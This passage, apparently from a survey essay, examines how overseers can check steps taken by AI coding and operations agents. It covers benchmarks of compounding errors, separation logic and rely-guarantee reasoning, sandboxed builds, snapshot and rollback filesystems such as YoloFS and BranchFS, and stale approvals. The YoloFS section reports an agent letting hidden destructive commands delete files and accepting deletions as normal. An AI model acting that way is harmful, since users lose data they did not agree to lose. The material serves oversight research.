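| Tasks in a row | 3 | 3 to 5 | 9 to 23 |
| Result counted | All old and new tests pass | All tests for the bug pass | Score with partial credit |
| From developers' code | 33.6% | 58.9% | Over 80% |
| From agent's code | 19.6% | 36.5% | At most 38.03% |
| Share of successes or score lost | 42% | 38% | More than half |

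If an agent fails a task even when it starts from clean code, inherited state can't lower its score on that task, so a benchmark of hard tasks can show only a small loss in points. The SWE-Milestone reviewers improved the descriptions until most milestones were solvable. Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which a model had fixed more than half the bugs when starting from clean code. Pan and colleagues do not describe any such selection.

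Scoring also affects the measured loss, which in SWE-Maintain is either 5.6 or 14.0 points depending on whether the old tests count. SWE-Milestone includes thousands of old tests in its score, so one early mistake can lower the results of many later milestones.

The tasks also differ in how much they depend on one another. Every chain in ChainSWE consists of bugs whose fixes change overlapping code. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks have no functional connection to the earlier ones. Its projects are also small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and a typical change involves 17 lines in one file. The SWE-Milestone repositories have between 48,000 and 476,000 lines, so a change can break far more code. Errors also have more time to accumulate in longer series, and in both shorter benchmarks the loss was already growing by the third task.

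The models also differ. Pan and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, neither of which appears in the SWE-Milestone results. Scores can change considerably from one model generation to the next. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 scored 36.29% on SWE-Milestone, while Opus 4.5 scored 25.85%. No study varied these factors one at a time, so how much of the difference each explains is still unknown.

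### Code that becomes longer and more tangled

In the three benchmarks above, people wrote most of the code that agents worked on. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents start from nothing and extend their own programs. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints, each of which adds requirements. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic corrections. The specification describes only what the program should do, so the agent decides how to organise the code.

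None of the 15 models solved any problem from beginning to end. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Leaving out the tests from earlier checkpoints raised this to 28.1%. As in SWE-Maintain, much of the difficulty was in keeping old behaviour intact.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. It gives each function *f* a weight:

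weight(*f*) = *C*(*f*) × √*L*(*f*)

Here *C* is the number of independent paths through the function, which rises with each "if" or loop, and *L* is the function's number of lines. Erosion is the share of total weight in functions with *C* above 10.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts and verbosity in 75.5%. In one attempt, Opus 4.7 added near-identical code for each new option, and the program's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python repositories with public histories and found that erosion rose in 53% of them. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the repositories. The two groups aren't closely matched, since the agents built new programs in a few large steps and many of the repositories were mature projects.

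Asking for better code helped at the start, but in most cases the code still deteriorated from one checkpoint to the next. An instruction to avoid common faults lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but it also lowered the share of checkpoints at which every test passed from 14.8% to 9.2%.

SlopCodeBench has no runs that start from clean code, so it can't show whether this deterioration causes later failures. SWE-Maintain found no sign that it does, but its episodes had only three small tasks. Badly organised code might still cause failures over a longer series of tasks.

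### Records that change on their own

Agents can also fail because of changes they didn't make and can't see. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this on ServiceNow, a commercial platform for managing a company's equipment, staff accounts and support requests. The test system has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which are automatic procedures that change records when certain conditions hold. In 50 of the 234 tasks, an agent has to complete a job averaging 13 steps without breaking a stated constraint.

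The paper gives an example with two workflows. One lowers an employee's security clearance by one level if the employee has more than three pieces of equipment. The other takes away any equipment that requires a higher clearance than the employee has. An agent has to assign two more items, D and E, to an employee whose clearance is exactly high enough for both:

1. The agent assigns D, and the system reports success.
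2. The employee now has more than three items, so the first workflow lowers the clearance.
3. The change in clearance triggers the second workflow, because some of the equipment now requires too high a level.
4. The agent assigns E, and the system again reports success, although the employee no longer has the clearance for it.

A local check would approve the second assignment if the checker relied on the clearance the agent read at the start.

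To measure the effect of this missing information, the researchers ran the 50 jobs under two conditions. In one, agents saw only the responses to their calls. In the other, they also saw an audit log, which lists every changed field with its old and new values:

| Model | Job done, responses only | Job done and constraints kept, responses only | Job done, with log | Job done and constraints kept, with log |
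|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

Without the log, agents completed many jobs but usually broke a constraint along the way. The log helped every model, but there were only 50 jobs, so each one counts for two percentage points. GPT-5.1, for example, went from one success to seven. The low success rates are also a poor guide to ordinary office work, because experts designed the jobs so that hidden workflows would cause violations.

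Even when models could see the changes, the best one failed 70% of the time. The amount of material may be one reason, since an example log in the paper has 88 entries across four tables. Including the log also multiplied the cost of each job by about 1.6 for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.9 for GPT-5.1. Gupta and colleagues tested whether models could do without the log by predicting the changes an action would cause. Accuracy stayed below 30%, and models often left out changes to tables that the action hadn't named.

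### From doing tasks to checking them

Nearly all these figures describe how well agents do tasks, but an overseer needs to know how often a checker accepts bad work or rejects good work. One part of World of Workflows comes close to measuring this. Gupta and colleagues gave models 50 finished sequences of actions in which a hidden workflow had led to a violation, and asked them to name the broken constraint and the action responsible. Adding the audit log raised accuracy up to tenfold, which is direct evidence that a checker benefits from seeing state changes. But every sequence contained a violation, so the test doesn't show how often a model would object to correct work.

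In SWE-Maintain, agents showed no measurable disadvantage when their earlier code passed all the tests. This suggests, though indirectly, that an overseer could prevent most of the measured loss by letting each new task start only if the repository passes every earlier test. Each agent could then rely on the code it inherits without knowing how earlier agents produced it, much as a worker in Ought's question tree relies on someone else's answer.

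The experiment didn't try this. It sorted the agents' code by whether it passed, and 68% of the starting points failed. An overseer applying this rule would have had to stop at each of these and have the code repaired. Nobody measured how often agents could make the repairs or how much work that would take. The failing cases also involved harder tasks, since agents succeeded in only 23.7% of them even when they started from the developers' code.

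The check also needs good tests. For 192 of the 300 tasks in SWE-Maintain, the tests came from the developers who had made the change. For the other 108, the researchers wrote tests from the instruction alone but still confirmed that the developers' solution passed. An overseer of new work has no such solution to check the tests against.

Even good tests can miss a problem that appears only in a later task. In one SWE-Maintain episode, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, in which some older names no longer exist. The developers had redefined those names once for the whole file, while the agent replaced them only where the task required. Its version passed the tests for that task and the next one. By the third task, the file contained newer code that used the old names elsewhere, and 8 of 10 tests failed.

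## When a check of one step is enough

A checker can safely judge one step alone if the facts the step needs are true, the step affects only what the checker knows about, and nothing else interferes while it runs. Computer scientists defined these conditions precisely to prove that programs are correct. They also apply to agents, although an agent's environment seldom enforces them.

### What an action leaves alone

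A description of an action normally states only what changes. "Rename `report.txt` to `summary.txt`" doesn't mention the other files in the folder, and people assume that those files stay as they were. In a formal proof, that assumption has to be stated. When John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried in 1969 to prove in logic that one person could reach another by phone, they had to add a premise that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With *n* actions and *m* facts, a proof may need *m* × *n* such premises, or 40,000 for 40 actions and 1,000 facts, a difficulty known as the frame problem.

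One remedy is to list what a step changes, called its write set, and assume that everything else stays the same. This assumption is called a frame condition. It can be true by definition in a logical proof, but it may be false for a shell command, so somebody has to check or enforce it.

### Hoare triples and the frame rule

A Hoare triple, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare, states what a step should achieve. The notation is {*P*} *C* {*Q*}. If the precondition *P* is true before step *C*, and *C* finishes, then the postcondition *Q* is true afterwards. One triple for moving a file is:

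```
{ report.txt exists, and archive is an empty folder }
  mv report.txt archive
{ archive contains report.txt }
```

The precondition includes whether the destination folder exists, which the Gemini CLI agent reportedly got wrong. Triples also show how to combine checks of single steps. If {*P*} *C*₁ {*Q*} and {*Q*} *C*₂ {*S*} both hold, then running *C*₁ and then *C*₂ leads from *P* to *S*. The first step must establish the second step's precondition.

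The triple above doesn't rule out a command that also deletes `notes.txt`. Separation logic, an extension of Hoare's logic, deals with this gap. Reynolds, in *Separation Logic* (2002), explains its main addition, a connective written as a star. *P* * *R* means that the storage can be split into two parts with nothing in common, so that *P* is true of one part and *R* of the other. People read it as "*P* and separately *R*". The star appears in the frame rule:

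```
     {P} C {Q}
-------------------
 {P * R} C {Q * R}
```

If the triple above the line is true and *C* doesn't change any variable mentioned in *R*, the triple below the line is also true. *R* can describe any number of files, and checking *C* doesn't require knowing what *R* is.

*Software Specification*, a set of course notes from the University of Lisbon, applies the frame rule to two memory cells, *x* and *y*, which both contain 0. After a command writes 2 into *x*, the rule implies that *y* still contains 0. With an ordinary "and" in place of the star, this conclusion could be false, because *x* and *y* might be two names for the same cell. Filesystems have the same problem, since two paths can lead to one file through a link. Reynolds points out that an older version of the rule, which used the ordinary "and", stops being reliable once programs can modify shared storage.

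A triple in separation logic is also a stronger claim than one in Hoare's original logic. O'Hearn's later article *Separation Logic* (2019) explains that *C* may touch only the storage that *P* describes and any storage that *C* creates. The checker of *C* therefore has to confirm that it stays within these limits, but afterwards nobody has to list everything that *C* left alone.

O'Hearn illustrates this with a procedure that deletes a tree-shaped data structure. The procedure calls itself on the left branch, calls itself on the right branch and then deletes the root. The indented lines below are the steps, and the others describe the storage that remains:

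```
root * left branch * right branch
    delete the left branch
root * right branch
    delete the right branch
root
    delete the root
nothing
```

Every call has the same short specification: it receives a tree and leaves nothing. By the frame rule, deleting the left branch doesn't damage the root or the right branch. Each call is therefore a context-free subtask, even though all the calls change the same memory.

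The star also suits steps that run at the same time. If two steps need separate parts of the storage, a checker can examine each alone and combine the results. This requirement is stricter than Bernstein's conditions, which let both steps read the same data. Agents often share files that all of them read and none of them change, so an overseer would want to distinguish reads from writes. Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg developed frame conditions that do this by listing what a command reads, writes and creates.

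### When others act at the same time

Some processes have to change the same data to do their work. Jones, in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983), covers these cases by adding two conditions to each process's specification:

- The rely-condition describes the changes that others may make while the process runs.
- The guarantee-condition describes what every change made by the process itself must satisfy.

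Both conditions compare an earlier state with a later one. If *t* is a value in the earlier state and *t′* is the same value later, *t′* = *t* means that the value doesn't change, and *t′* ≤ *t* means that it never rises. Two processes can work together if each one's guarantee implies what the other relies on:

guarantee₁ ⇒ rely₂ and guarantee₂ ⇒ rely₁

Jones uses the example of finding the first item in a list with a certain property. Suppose several agents look for the first error in a log of 100 lines, and each searches its own share of the lines. A shared number *t* starts at 101 and holds the line number of the earliest error found so far. Each agent relies on the log staying the same and on *t* never rising. In turn, each guarantees that it will leave the log alone and change *t* only by lowering it to the number of a line with an error. An agent that sees *t* = 40 can safely skip line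 70, whatever the others are doing.

The guarantee also rules out lost updates. If two agents both read *t* as 101, one may store 40 and the other may then store 70, which raises *t* and breaks the guarantee. One of Jones's programs avoids this by letting a single process control *t*, which compares each proposed number with the current one and keeps the lower.

In earlier methods, developers proved each finished part correct separately and then checked whether the proofs interfered with each other. Jones objected that a failure this late could reveal that people had already built on a false assumption. In his method, developers compare the rely- and guarantee-conditions before they work on the parts. He cautioned that the method had worked only for a narrow class of problems and didn't yet handle deadlock, in which processes wait for one another forever.

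### The condition missing from the timeout example

In the timeout example, agent A's loader and agent B's client both converted the same number from seconds to milliseconds. Checking that the loader returns seconds, and will still do so in the combined repository, would have exposed the error.

In separation logic, B's precondition would have to mention the loader's unit, which A changes. Both steps need the same part of the environment, so their preconditions couldn't be joined with a star and the steps couldn't be checked separately. In Jones's terms, B relies on the unit staying the same, and A can't guarantee this because its purpose is to change the unit. The conflict would be visible before either agent wrote any code.

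Neither subtask's description included such a condition. Jones's method treats a process specified without one as relying on other processes to change nothing and guaranteeing nothing about its own changes. Two subtasks that share the loader can't both keep these defaults, because each may change what the other relies on. By this standard, the overseer should not have handed out A and B as independent tasks.

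Nobody was in a good position to write the missing condition alone. The overseer knew that A would change the unit but may not have known that the download client called the loader. B's agent knew from the code that the loader returned seconds but knew nothing about A. B's agent therefore had to report its assumption, and the overseer had to compare it with A's task. B's test already contained the assumption, because its stand-in for the loader returned 30. The overseer could have found the mismatch by calling the real loader with the same settings in the combined repository, which would have returned 30,000. The loader's maintainer could also have prevented the problem by including the unit in the function's name. A would then have had to rename the function, and B's call to the old name would have failed.

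Some conditions become relevant only after the overseer has divided the work. Jones describes two modules whose specifications refer to sets. A developer later decides to store the sets as lists, and the second module starts to depend on the list being sorted. The first module's specification couldn't have included this guarantee, because sets have no order, so the developer has to check again that the modules fit. Similarly, "the timeout from the settings" has no unit until someone decides how to represent it. An overseer would therefore need to revisit the conditions after such decisions.

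### Builds that fail on undeclared reads

Build tools, which turn source code into programs, can enforce some of these conditions. Google's Bazel requires developers to list each build step's inputs, such as source files and libraries. It can run the step in a sandbox that contains only the listed project files, so a step that tries to read an unlisted project file normally fails. Nix, a package manager, builds whole packages in a similar way, usually without network access.

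These failures expose hidden dependencies. If a step can read only its declared inputs, the tool can also store the result and reuse it whenever the same inputs recur. Ought's programs matched stored results only by the text of a question, whereas Bazel stores a test result under a hash of the command and the contents of its inputs. When an agent edits an input file, the hash changes, and the old "tests passed" result no longer applies.

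Bazel's sandbox isolates a build only partially. It often leaves the machine's own programs and libraries readable, and a build can usually read the clock, so a program that includes the current date in its output can produce different results from the same declared inputs. Reusing a stored output also works only for steps whose whole purpose is to produce that output. It doesn't work for a step that sends a payment, because returning a stored "payment sent" message doesn't send another payment.

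### Directory contracts in EvoX Genesis

EvoX Genesis, a system for long programming projects by AI agents, limits what an agent may change but lets it read everything. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, describe an agent's position as *w* = (*v*, *p*), where *v* is an accepted version of the repository and *p* is a directory. The agent can read all of *v* but has permission to write only within *p*. Each piece of work is an episode with a limited number of turns:

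1. A managing agent gives another agent an objective and a directory.
2. The system builds the agent's prompt from files called `CONTEXT.md`, which state the interfaces and rules for each directory on the path from the repository's root to *p*.
3. The agent works in a separate copy of *v* and returns its changes with a report.
4. The manager reviews the changes with the help of compiler messages, tests and a check that they stay within *p*. It accepts them, asks for improvements or rejects them.
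5. Accepted changes become part of the next version, together with any new tests and directory contracts. The system discards the agent's conversation.

The timeout error could still occur under these rules, even though A and B would start from the same version, work in different directories and stay within their permissions. If the loader and the client had separate directories, B's prompt wouldn't automatically include the loader's contract. B's agent could open that contract, but it would still describe the old loader. The manager who combined the changes would be the first who could notice the conflict.

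In the largest of several case studies reported by Huang and colleagues, agents built a C compiler from an empty project in 123 hours and 1,019 recorded episodes. The compiler has about 220,000 lines of Rust code. The researchers measured progress with a fixed set of 100 random C programs generated by a tool called Csmith. At first 61 passed. After repairs 93 passed, and all 93 still passed at a later revision. The other seven ran out of time with both the new compiler and Clang, an established compiler.

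In another case, agents wrote software for displaying 3D graphics in a web browser. The researchers tested three successive versions on the same 2,019 pages, of which 1,954, 1,996 and 2,017 passed. Between the first two versions, one part of the test suite gained 39 passing pages but lost five. Managers had presumably accepted the changes that broke these five pages, so their reviews of individual contributions missed damage that the full test suite revealed.

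Agents inherit the tests too, and these can change along with the code. Two groups of agents, each using a different language model, continued work on the same existing compiler. One group's collection of test programs shrank from 1,870 to 1,820 through documented exclusions, for reasons such as unsupported features, and its final compiler passed all 1,820. The other group's compiler passed 1,445 of 1,448, but the two scores are hard to compare because the groups used different selections of tests. An overseer who relies on inherited tests would also have to check any changes to them.

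The case studies show that agents can continue a large project for days without sharing a conversation. Huang and colleagues ran each project only once and never without the directory contracts, so we can't tell how much the contracts contributed. A capable model with good tests might have done as well under a simpler arrangement. The researchers plan to compare delegation with a flat team, and fresh sessions with continuous ones. They also plan to change only the contracts and other records while keeping the code identical.

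### Replacing all other parts with trusted ones

When a combined system fails, a checker has to find the part responsible. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, Anthropic, February 2026) describes a way to do this for a new C compiler. The agents were trying to compile the Linux kernel, which consists of many source files. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

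Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, as a trusted substitute. A test program compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, the test program could narrow the search by compiling some of those files with GCC as well. Different agents could then work on bugs in different files.

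The method can be fast when one file is responsible. If each round rules out half of the remaining files, searching 1,024 files takes ten rounds. But some pairs of files failed together even though each file worked alone, like the two changes in the timeout example. With 1,024 files, there are 523,776 possible pairs. To find the failing pairs, Carlini needed delta debugging, a systematic search for a small combination that still causes the failure.

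The substitution requires a trusted version of every other part, and the trusted and untrusted parts must work together, as files compiled by GCC and by the new compiler could. An agent that replaces an existing component may have such a version, but an agent that builds something new usually doesn't.

### Where these conditions fail

Separation logic requires knowing a step's footprint, which a program can sometimes compute. Infer, an analysis tool used at Facebook, computes footprints for source code. As O'Hearn describes it, Infer starts with an empty precondition. When it reaches a command that writes to cell *x*, it adds the requirement that *x* exists. If the next command writes to *y*, it adds the same requirement for *y* and uses the frame rule to conclude that *x* keeps its value. Infer can therefore examine a change to a codebase of millions of lines without analysing all of it,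 and in 2019 it caught thousands of bugs a month. It proves properties weaker than full correctness, and they don't include whether the program does what its user wanted.

An agent's commands are harder to analyse because many of them run other programs, and a request to a website runs code that the agent can't see. Comparing the files before and after a step can reveal what it changed but not everything it read. If an overseer plays safe by declaring the whole disk as the step's footprint, the frame rule can't protect any file on the disk from that step.

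Even with correct footprints, a check can miss a conflict over an invariant that nobody wrote down. When two agents each shut down one of a website's two servers, their footprints are separate and both triples can be true. The checker can detect the conflict only if the preconditions require one server to stay up. Tests are a common way to record such requirements. In SWE-Maintain, inherited code that passed its tests caused no measurable loss, but tests cover only the requirements someone thought to test.

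Writing every requirement as a formal proof would take an enormous amount of work. O'Hearn cites a project that verified about 1,300 lines of a commercial operating system's core. The proof took 216,000 lines, and its framework took four person-years to develop. People may accept that much work for a small program that many others depend on, but hardly for an agent's routine edits.

Other goals depend on several steps together. Suppose ten agents each add a page to a website, and one labels a button "Delete", another "Remove" and a third "Discard". Each label is reasonable on its own, so a checker who sees only one page has no reason to object. The overseer can let a checker catch this on a single page by choosing a word in advance and including it in every task description, but this only works for differences the overseer expects. To judge whether the ten pages are easy to understand together,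 someone has to look at all of them.

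## Recording and restoring the state around a step

A snapshot, a stored copy of some or all of the environment state, can supply facts that a subtask's description leaves out. With a snapshot from just before the command `mv report.txt archive`, for example, a checker can:

- look up whether `archive` was a folder
- run the command on a copy of the snapshot and examine the result
- restore the snapshot if the result is wrong.

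Running a step again also tests whether the snapshot contains everything the step depends on. If the same command gives different results from the same snapshot, it depends on something outside the snapshot, such as the clock or a remote service. Matching results are weaker evidence, because a remote service may have returned the same response twice.

### Copy-on-write

Saving a full copy before every step quickly becomes impractical. An agent that takes 300 steps in a 10-gigabyte project would need 3,000 gigabytes of storage. Copy-on-write avoids this by storing only the changes. At first the snapshot and the agent's working copy share all their data. When a step changes something, the system writes the new version to a separate layer and leaves the original alone. Suppose a step edits `a.txt` and deletes `c.txt`:

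```
original files     a.txt (old)    b.txt    c.txt
new layer          a.txt (new)             c.txt deleted
agent's view       a.txt (new)    b.txt
```

The system accepts the step by applying the layer to the original files, or rejects it by deleting the layer. Some systems copy only the blocks (small pieces of a file) that a step changes. Others copy the whole file the first time a step changes it, which is simpler but slow for large files.

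Git, the usual version-control program, also keeps earlier versions of files, but Zhong and colleagues consider it insufficient for undoing an agent's work. It doesn't track files outside the repository or files the user has set it to ignore, which often include passwords and large data files. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

### BranchFS

An agent may have several ideas for fixing a bug and want to try them all at once. BranchFS, a filesystem that Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, designed for this purpose, gives each attempt its own view of the project:

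1. **Fork.** BranchFS creates several branches from one workspace, each with an empty layer. The original workspace becomes read-only.
2. **Explore.** The agent works in all the branches at once. When it opens a file, BranchFS looks first in that branch's layer, then in any branches above it and finally in the original folder. The first change to a file copies the whole file into the layer.
3. **Commit.** When a branch succeeds, for example by passing the tests, BranchFS applies its deletions and changed files to the workspace.
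4. **Invalidate.** The other branches can no longer commit, because they started from a workspace that has since changed.

The agent can abandon a failed branch at any time without affecting the others. It can also fork a branch again to try variations of one idea.

The workspace stays frozen, so its files are the same at the commit as they were at the fork. A checker's approval of a branch's changes to those files therefore still holds when BranchFS applies them. However, only one branch can be committed, even if two branches fixed different bugs.

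Choosing the first success also relies heavily on the tests. If a wrong fix passes them first, it invalidates a correct one that would have finished a minute later. Wang and Zheng's accompanying library has another mode that runs all the candidates and commits the one with the highest score.

BranchFS isolates only files, and a link in the workspace can still lead to an unprotected file elsewhere on the disk. Wang and Zheng also proposed an addition to Linux, called `branch()`, that would isolate each branch's processes and stop them when the branch ends, but they hadn't yet built it.

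### YoloFS

YoloFS, the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built after their survey of 290 reports, covers every file the agent can reach and records the effects of each command:

1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS puts all the changes in a staging area, so the real files stay as they were, but later commands see the changed versions.
2. If the command tries to open a file that requires permission, such as a private key, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user.
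3. After the command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
4. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned states for later inspection.
5. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits or discards them. The agent can't commit its own work.

YoloFS keeps a journal that records every change to a file with a reference to the previous version. A checker can therefore work out the effects of one command from that command's entries alone, without replaying earlier commands.

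### Commands with hidden side effects

To test whether this information helps, Zhong and colleagues created 11 small projects in which a routine command secretly did damage. In one, a command that was supposed to check the code for errors deleted source files. Some commands were readable scripts, and three were compiled programs without source code. The agent was Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

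Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects. In the other project, it decompiled the program and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in 8 projects, although nobody had told it to look for destructive changes.

In the remaining 3, the agent accepted the changes:

- A deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but thought it was normal.
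- An installer replaced the project's settings with defaults.
- A program for correcting settings reset them.

The changes stayed in the staging area, so the user could still reject them. The experiment didn't measure whether users would have done so. In these cases the agent could see which files had changed, but it misjudged whether the user would want the changes.

The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so each list of changes was short. A large build can create thousands of files, and a user or agent could easily overlook one bad change among them. All 11 commands in the test were harmful, so the results can't show how often an agent would undo a change the user wanted.

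A second test used 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, so the extra information and permission rules didn't noticeably hinder it. With YoloFS, the user had to respond an average of 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9, which matched the 0.4 average for Codex without YoloFS.

### The cost of snapshots

Wang and Zheng measured how long the main BranchFS operations take:

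| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Create a branch of 100 files | 0.29 ms |
| Create a branch of 10,000 files | 0.31 ms |
| Commit a change of 1 kilobyte | 0.32 ms |
| Commit a change of 1 megabyte | 2.1 ms |
| Discard a change of 1 megabyte | 0.89 ms |

Creating a branch takes about the same time for any project size, because BranchFS copies nothing until a file changes. BranchFS normally read files at 1,655 megabytes per second, compared with 8,800 for the ordinary filesystem. A shortcut for unmodified files raised this to 7,236. Wang and Zheng consider these speeds sufficient because an agent spends most of its time waiting for a language model, which takes between 0.1 and 10 seconds to reply.

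Zhong and colleagues got much worse results for BranchFS when they compared it with their own system. They used a 1-gigabyte file in the staging area and measured the change in speed relative to Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem:

| Operation | YoloFS | BranchFS |
|---|---|---|
| Read in order, from memory | +1% | −62% |
| Read in random order, from memory | 0% | −93% |
| Write in order | −2% | −85% |
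| Write in random order | −1% | −84% |

The two groups' results don't necessarily conflict, because Zhong and colleagues read and wrote in much smaller pieces and BranchFS's shortcut doesn't apply to modified files. But when Zhong and colleagues compiled the Linux kernel, BranchFS added over two minutes to a 20-second build and then failed because of a bug. YoloFS took as long as Ext4 for the whole series of kernel changes, plus 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files.

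### Undoing repairs to a cloud service

A cloud service runs on many machines and has users who expect it to keep working, so an agent usually can't repair it in a private copy. STRATUS, a system by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, lets agents repair the live service but undoes any repair that leaves it worse than before. It gives each state *s* a severity:

µ(*s*) = *w*₁ × *A* + *w*₂ × *V* + *w*₃ × *L*

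Here *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* is the number of broken service agreements, such as a promised response time, and *L* is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w* express how much each matters. If the whole service is down, the severity is infinite. Each repair then follows the same procedure:

1. The repair agent records the current state, *s*.
2. It runs a plan of up to 20 commands, which leads to a new state, *s′*.
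3. If µ(*s′*) ≤ µ(*s*), the agent keeps the changes. Otherwise, an undo agent restores *s*.

The paper illustrates the rule with several repairs:

| Repair | Severity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Move programs off a machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | Kept |
| Upgrade a program | 15 → 22 → 11 | Kept |
| Upgrade to a faulty version | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undone, back to 15 |

Both successful repairs made the service worse before they made it better. If STRATUS had applied its rule after every command, it would have undone them before they were finished. A rule like this therefore has to apply to the whole plan rather than to each step.

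If undoing works perfectly and only one agent changes the service at a time, the rule guarantees that no completed repair leaves the severity higher than it started. STRATUS records each change so that it can undo them in reverse order. It either refuses a command it can't reverse or replaces it with one it can. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on 13 simulated failures, with GPT-4o as the model. STRATUS fixed 9 when it could undo a failed repair and try again, but only 3 when it retried without undoing, and 2 with a single attempt. According to the researchers, failed repairs left the service in a worse state, which made the next attempt harder. The benefit of undoing was large, though the exact rates are uncertain with so few problems.

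The severity score covers only what the service monitors. If a repair deletes an old backup without triggering an alert, the score doesn't change, and STRATUS keeps the result. A poor repair can also score well. In eight problems from a second benchmark, STRATUS restarted the failing programs, which worked because the simulated faults disappeared after a restart. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not fix real faults. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey that recommends reversible agent actions, found that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

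### What a snapshot can't restore

Undoing a faulty upgrade returns the service to its earlier state, but it doesn't help customers whose requests failed in the meantime. File snapshots leave out even more:

- **Running processes.** Restoring the files doesn't stop a server that the step started or reset the data in its memory. A snapshot of a whole virtual machine can include memory, but it takes more time and storage.
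- **Remote services.** An order stays in a shop's database after the agent's own computer returns to its earlier state.
- **Sent messages.** The recipient may already have read an email or acted on it.
- **Leaked secrets.** Changing a stolen password prevents further use of it, but can't recover what someone has already copied. For this reason, YoloFS asks before a command reads a sensitive file.
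- **Time.** A restored program may contain a login that has since expired, or run a scheduled job a second time.

Sometimes an agent can't tell whether there is anything to undo. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, gives the example of a payment service whose reply is lost after it charges a customer. The agent sees only a connection timeout. Its own files look the same whether or not the payment went through, and paying again might charge the customer twice. The agent can look up the payment before trying again. Some services also accept an identifier with each request, which lets them recognise a repeated request and charge only once.

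Users can seldom take a snapshot of a live account, because the provider controls the database. Restoring an old state could also destroy other people's work. If an agent sent a wrong email from a shared mailbox at 9:05, returning the mailbox to its 9:00 state would remove every message that arrived after 9:00 but leave the wrong email in the recipient's inbox.

An overseer therefore usually needs a replica, a separate copy of the service where a step can run without real consequences. The Agent-Diff benchmark provides replicas of several services. The result of running a step in a replica is informative only if the replica behaves like the original service and applies any automatic rules that change records.

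If the step has already run on the live account, the agent can only take a compensating action, a new step that makes up for the old one, such as refunding a payment or sending a correction. This may be good enough, but it doesn't restore the pre-state. A refund appears on the customer's statement as a second transaction, and people who read the first email will still remember it after a correction.

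### Holding back outward actions

A system can reduce the need for compensation by delaying actions that it can't undo. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. It makes local changes in a separate copy and puts messages and other outward actions in an outbox. It then examines everything together and releases or discards all of it.

Suppose an agent investigates a server failure. It reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message for colleagues. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but the message may contain information derived from the key. Cordon records which earlier results each result came from, so it can trace the message back to the log before it is sent.

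The researchers tested 45 tasks that led an unprotected agent to violate a policy. Cordon stopped all 45 violations before they took effect, while the checks the researchers had adapted from existing defences stopped 14. The researchers chose these tasks for their risks, so the results don't show how common such violations are in ordinary work.

Holding actions back works best at the end of a task. An agent that has to book a flight before it can choose a hotel needs the airline's answer to continue, and a booking request held in the outbox gets no answer. Once Cordon has released an action, it can only record the action and help compensate for it.

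### Approvals that go out of date

An approval based on a snapshot may no longer fit the live state when the step runs. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies this problem in agents under its established name, time-of-check to time-of-use. *Approved Too Late* (2026) points out that the overseer must determine both whether the action was acceptable when someone checked it and whether the approval still holds when the system applies the action.

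*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem in a program that collects approvals for coding agents. While one session waited for approval to write to a file, a second session got its own approval and changed the same file. When the program released the first session's write, it checked who was writing, where, and with what permission. All three were valid, so the old write replaced the newer version.

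A version check prevents this. Each file or record has a version number that goes up with every change. The approval includes the number the checker saw, and the write goes ahead only if that number is still current. In controlled tests by Zhang and colleagues, this rule blocked all 160 conflicting writes. Web services and Kubernetes already offer such checks. If a check fails, the overseer takes a new snapshot and has the step checked again.

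The comparison and the write have to happen as one indivisible operation. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when they are separate, using 16 kinds of database changes. When the researchers deliberately made another change between the check and the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check.

The check also has to cover everything the step relies on, which may be more than the file it changes. In the timeout example, agent A changed only the loader, so the version number of the client that B edited stayed the same. B's approval would have needed to include the loader's version number as well. It is difficult to get a complete list of the files a step relies on. YoloFS, for instance, records every change but records only the reads that it blocks or asks the user about.

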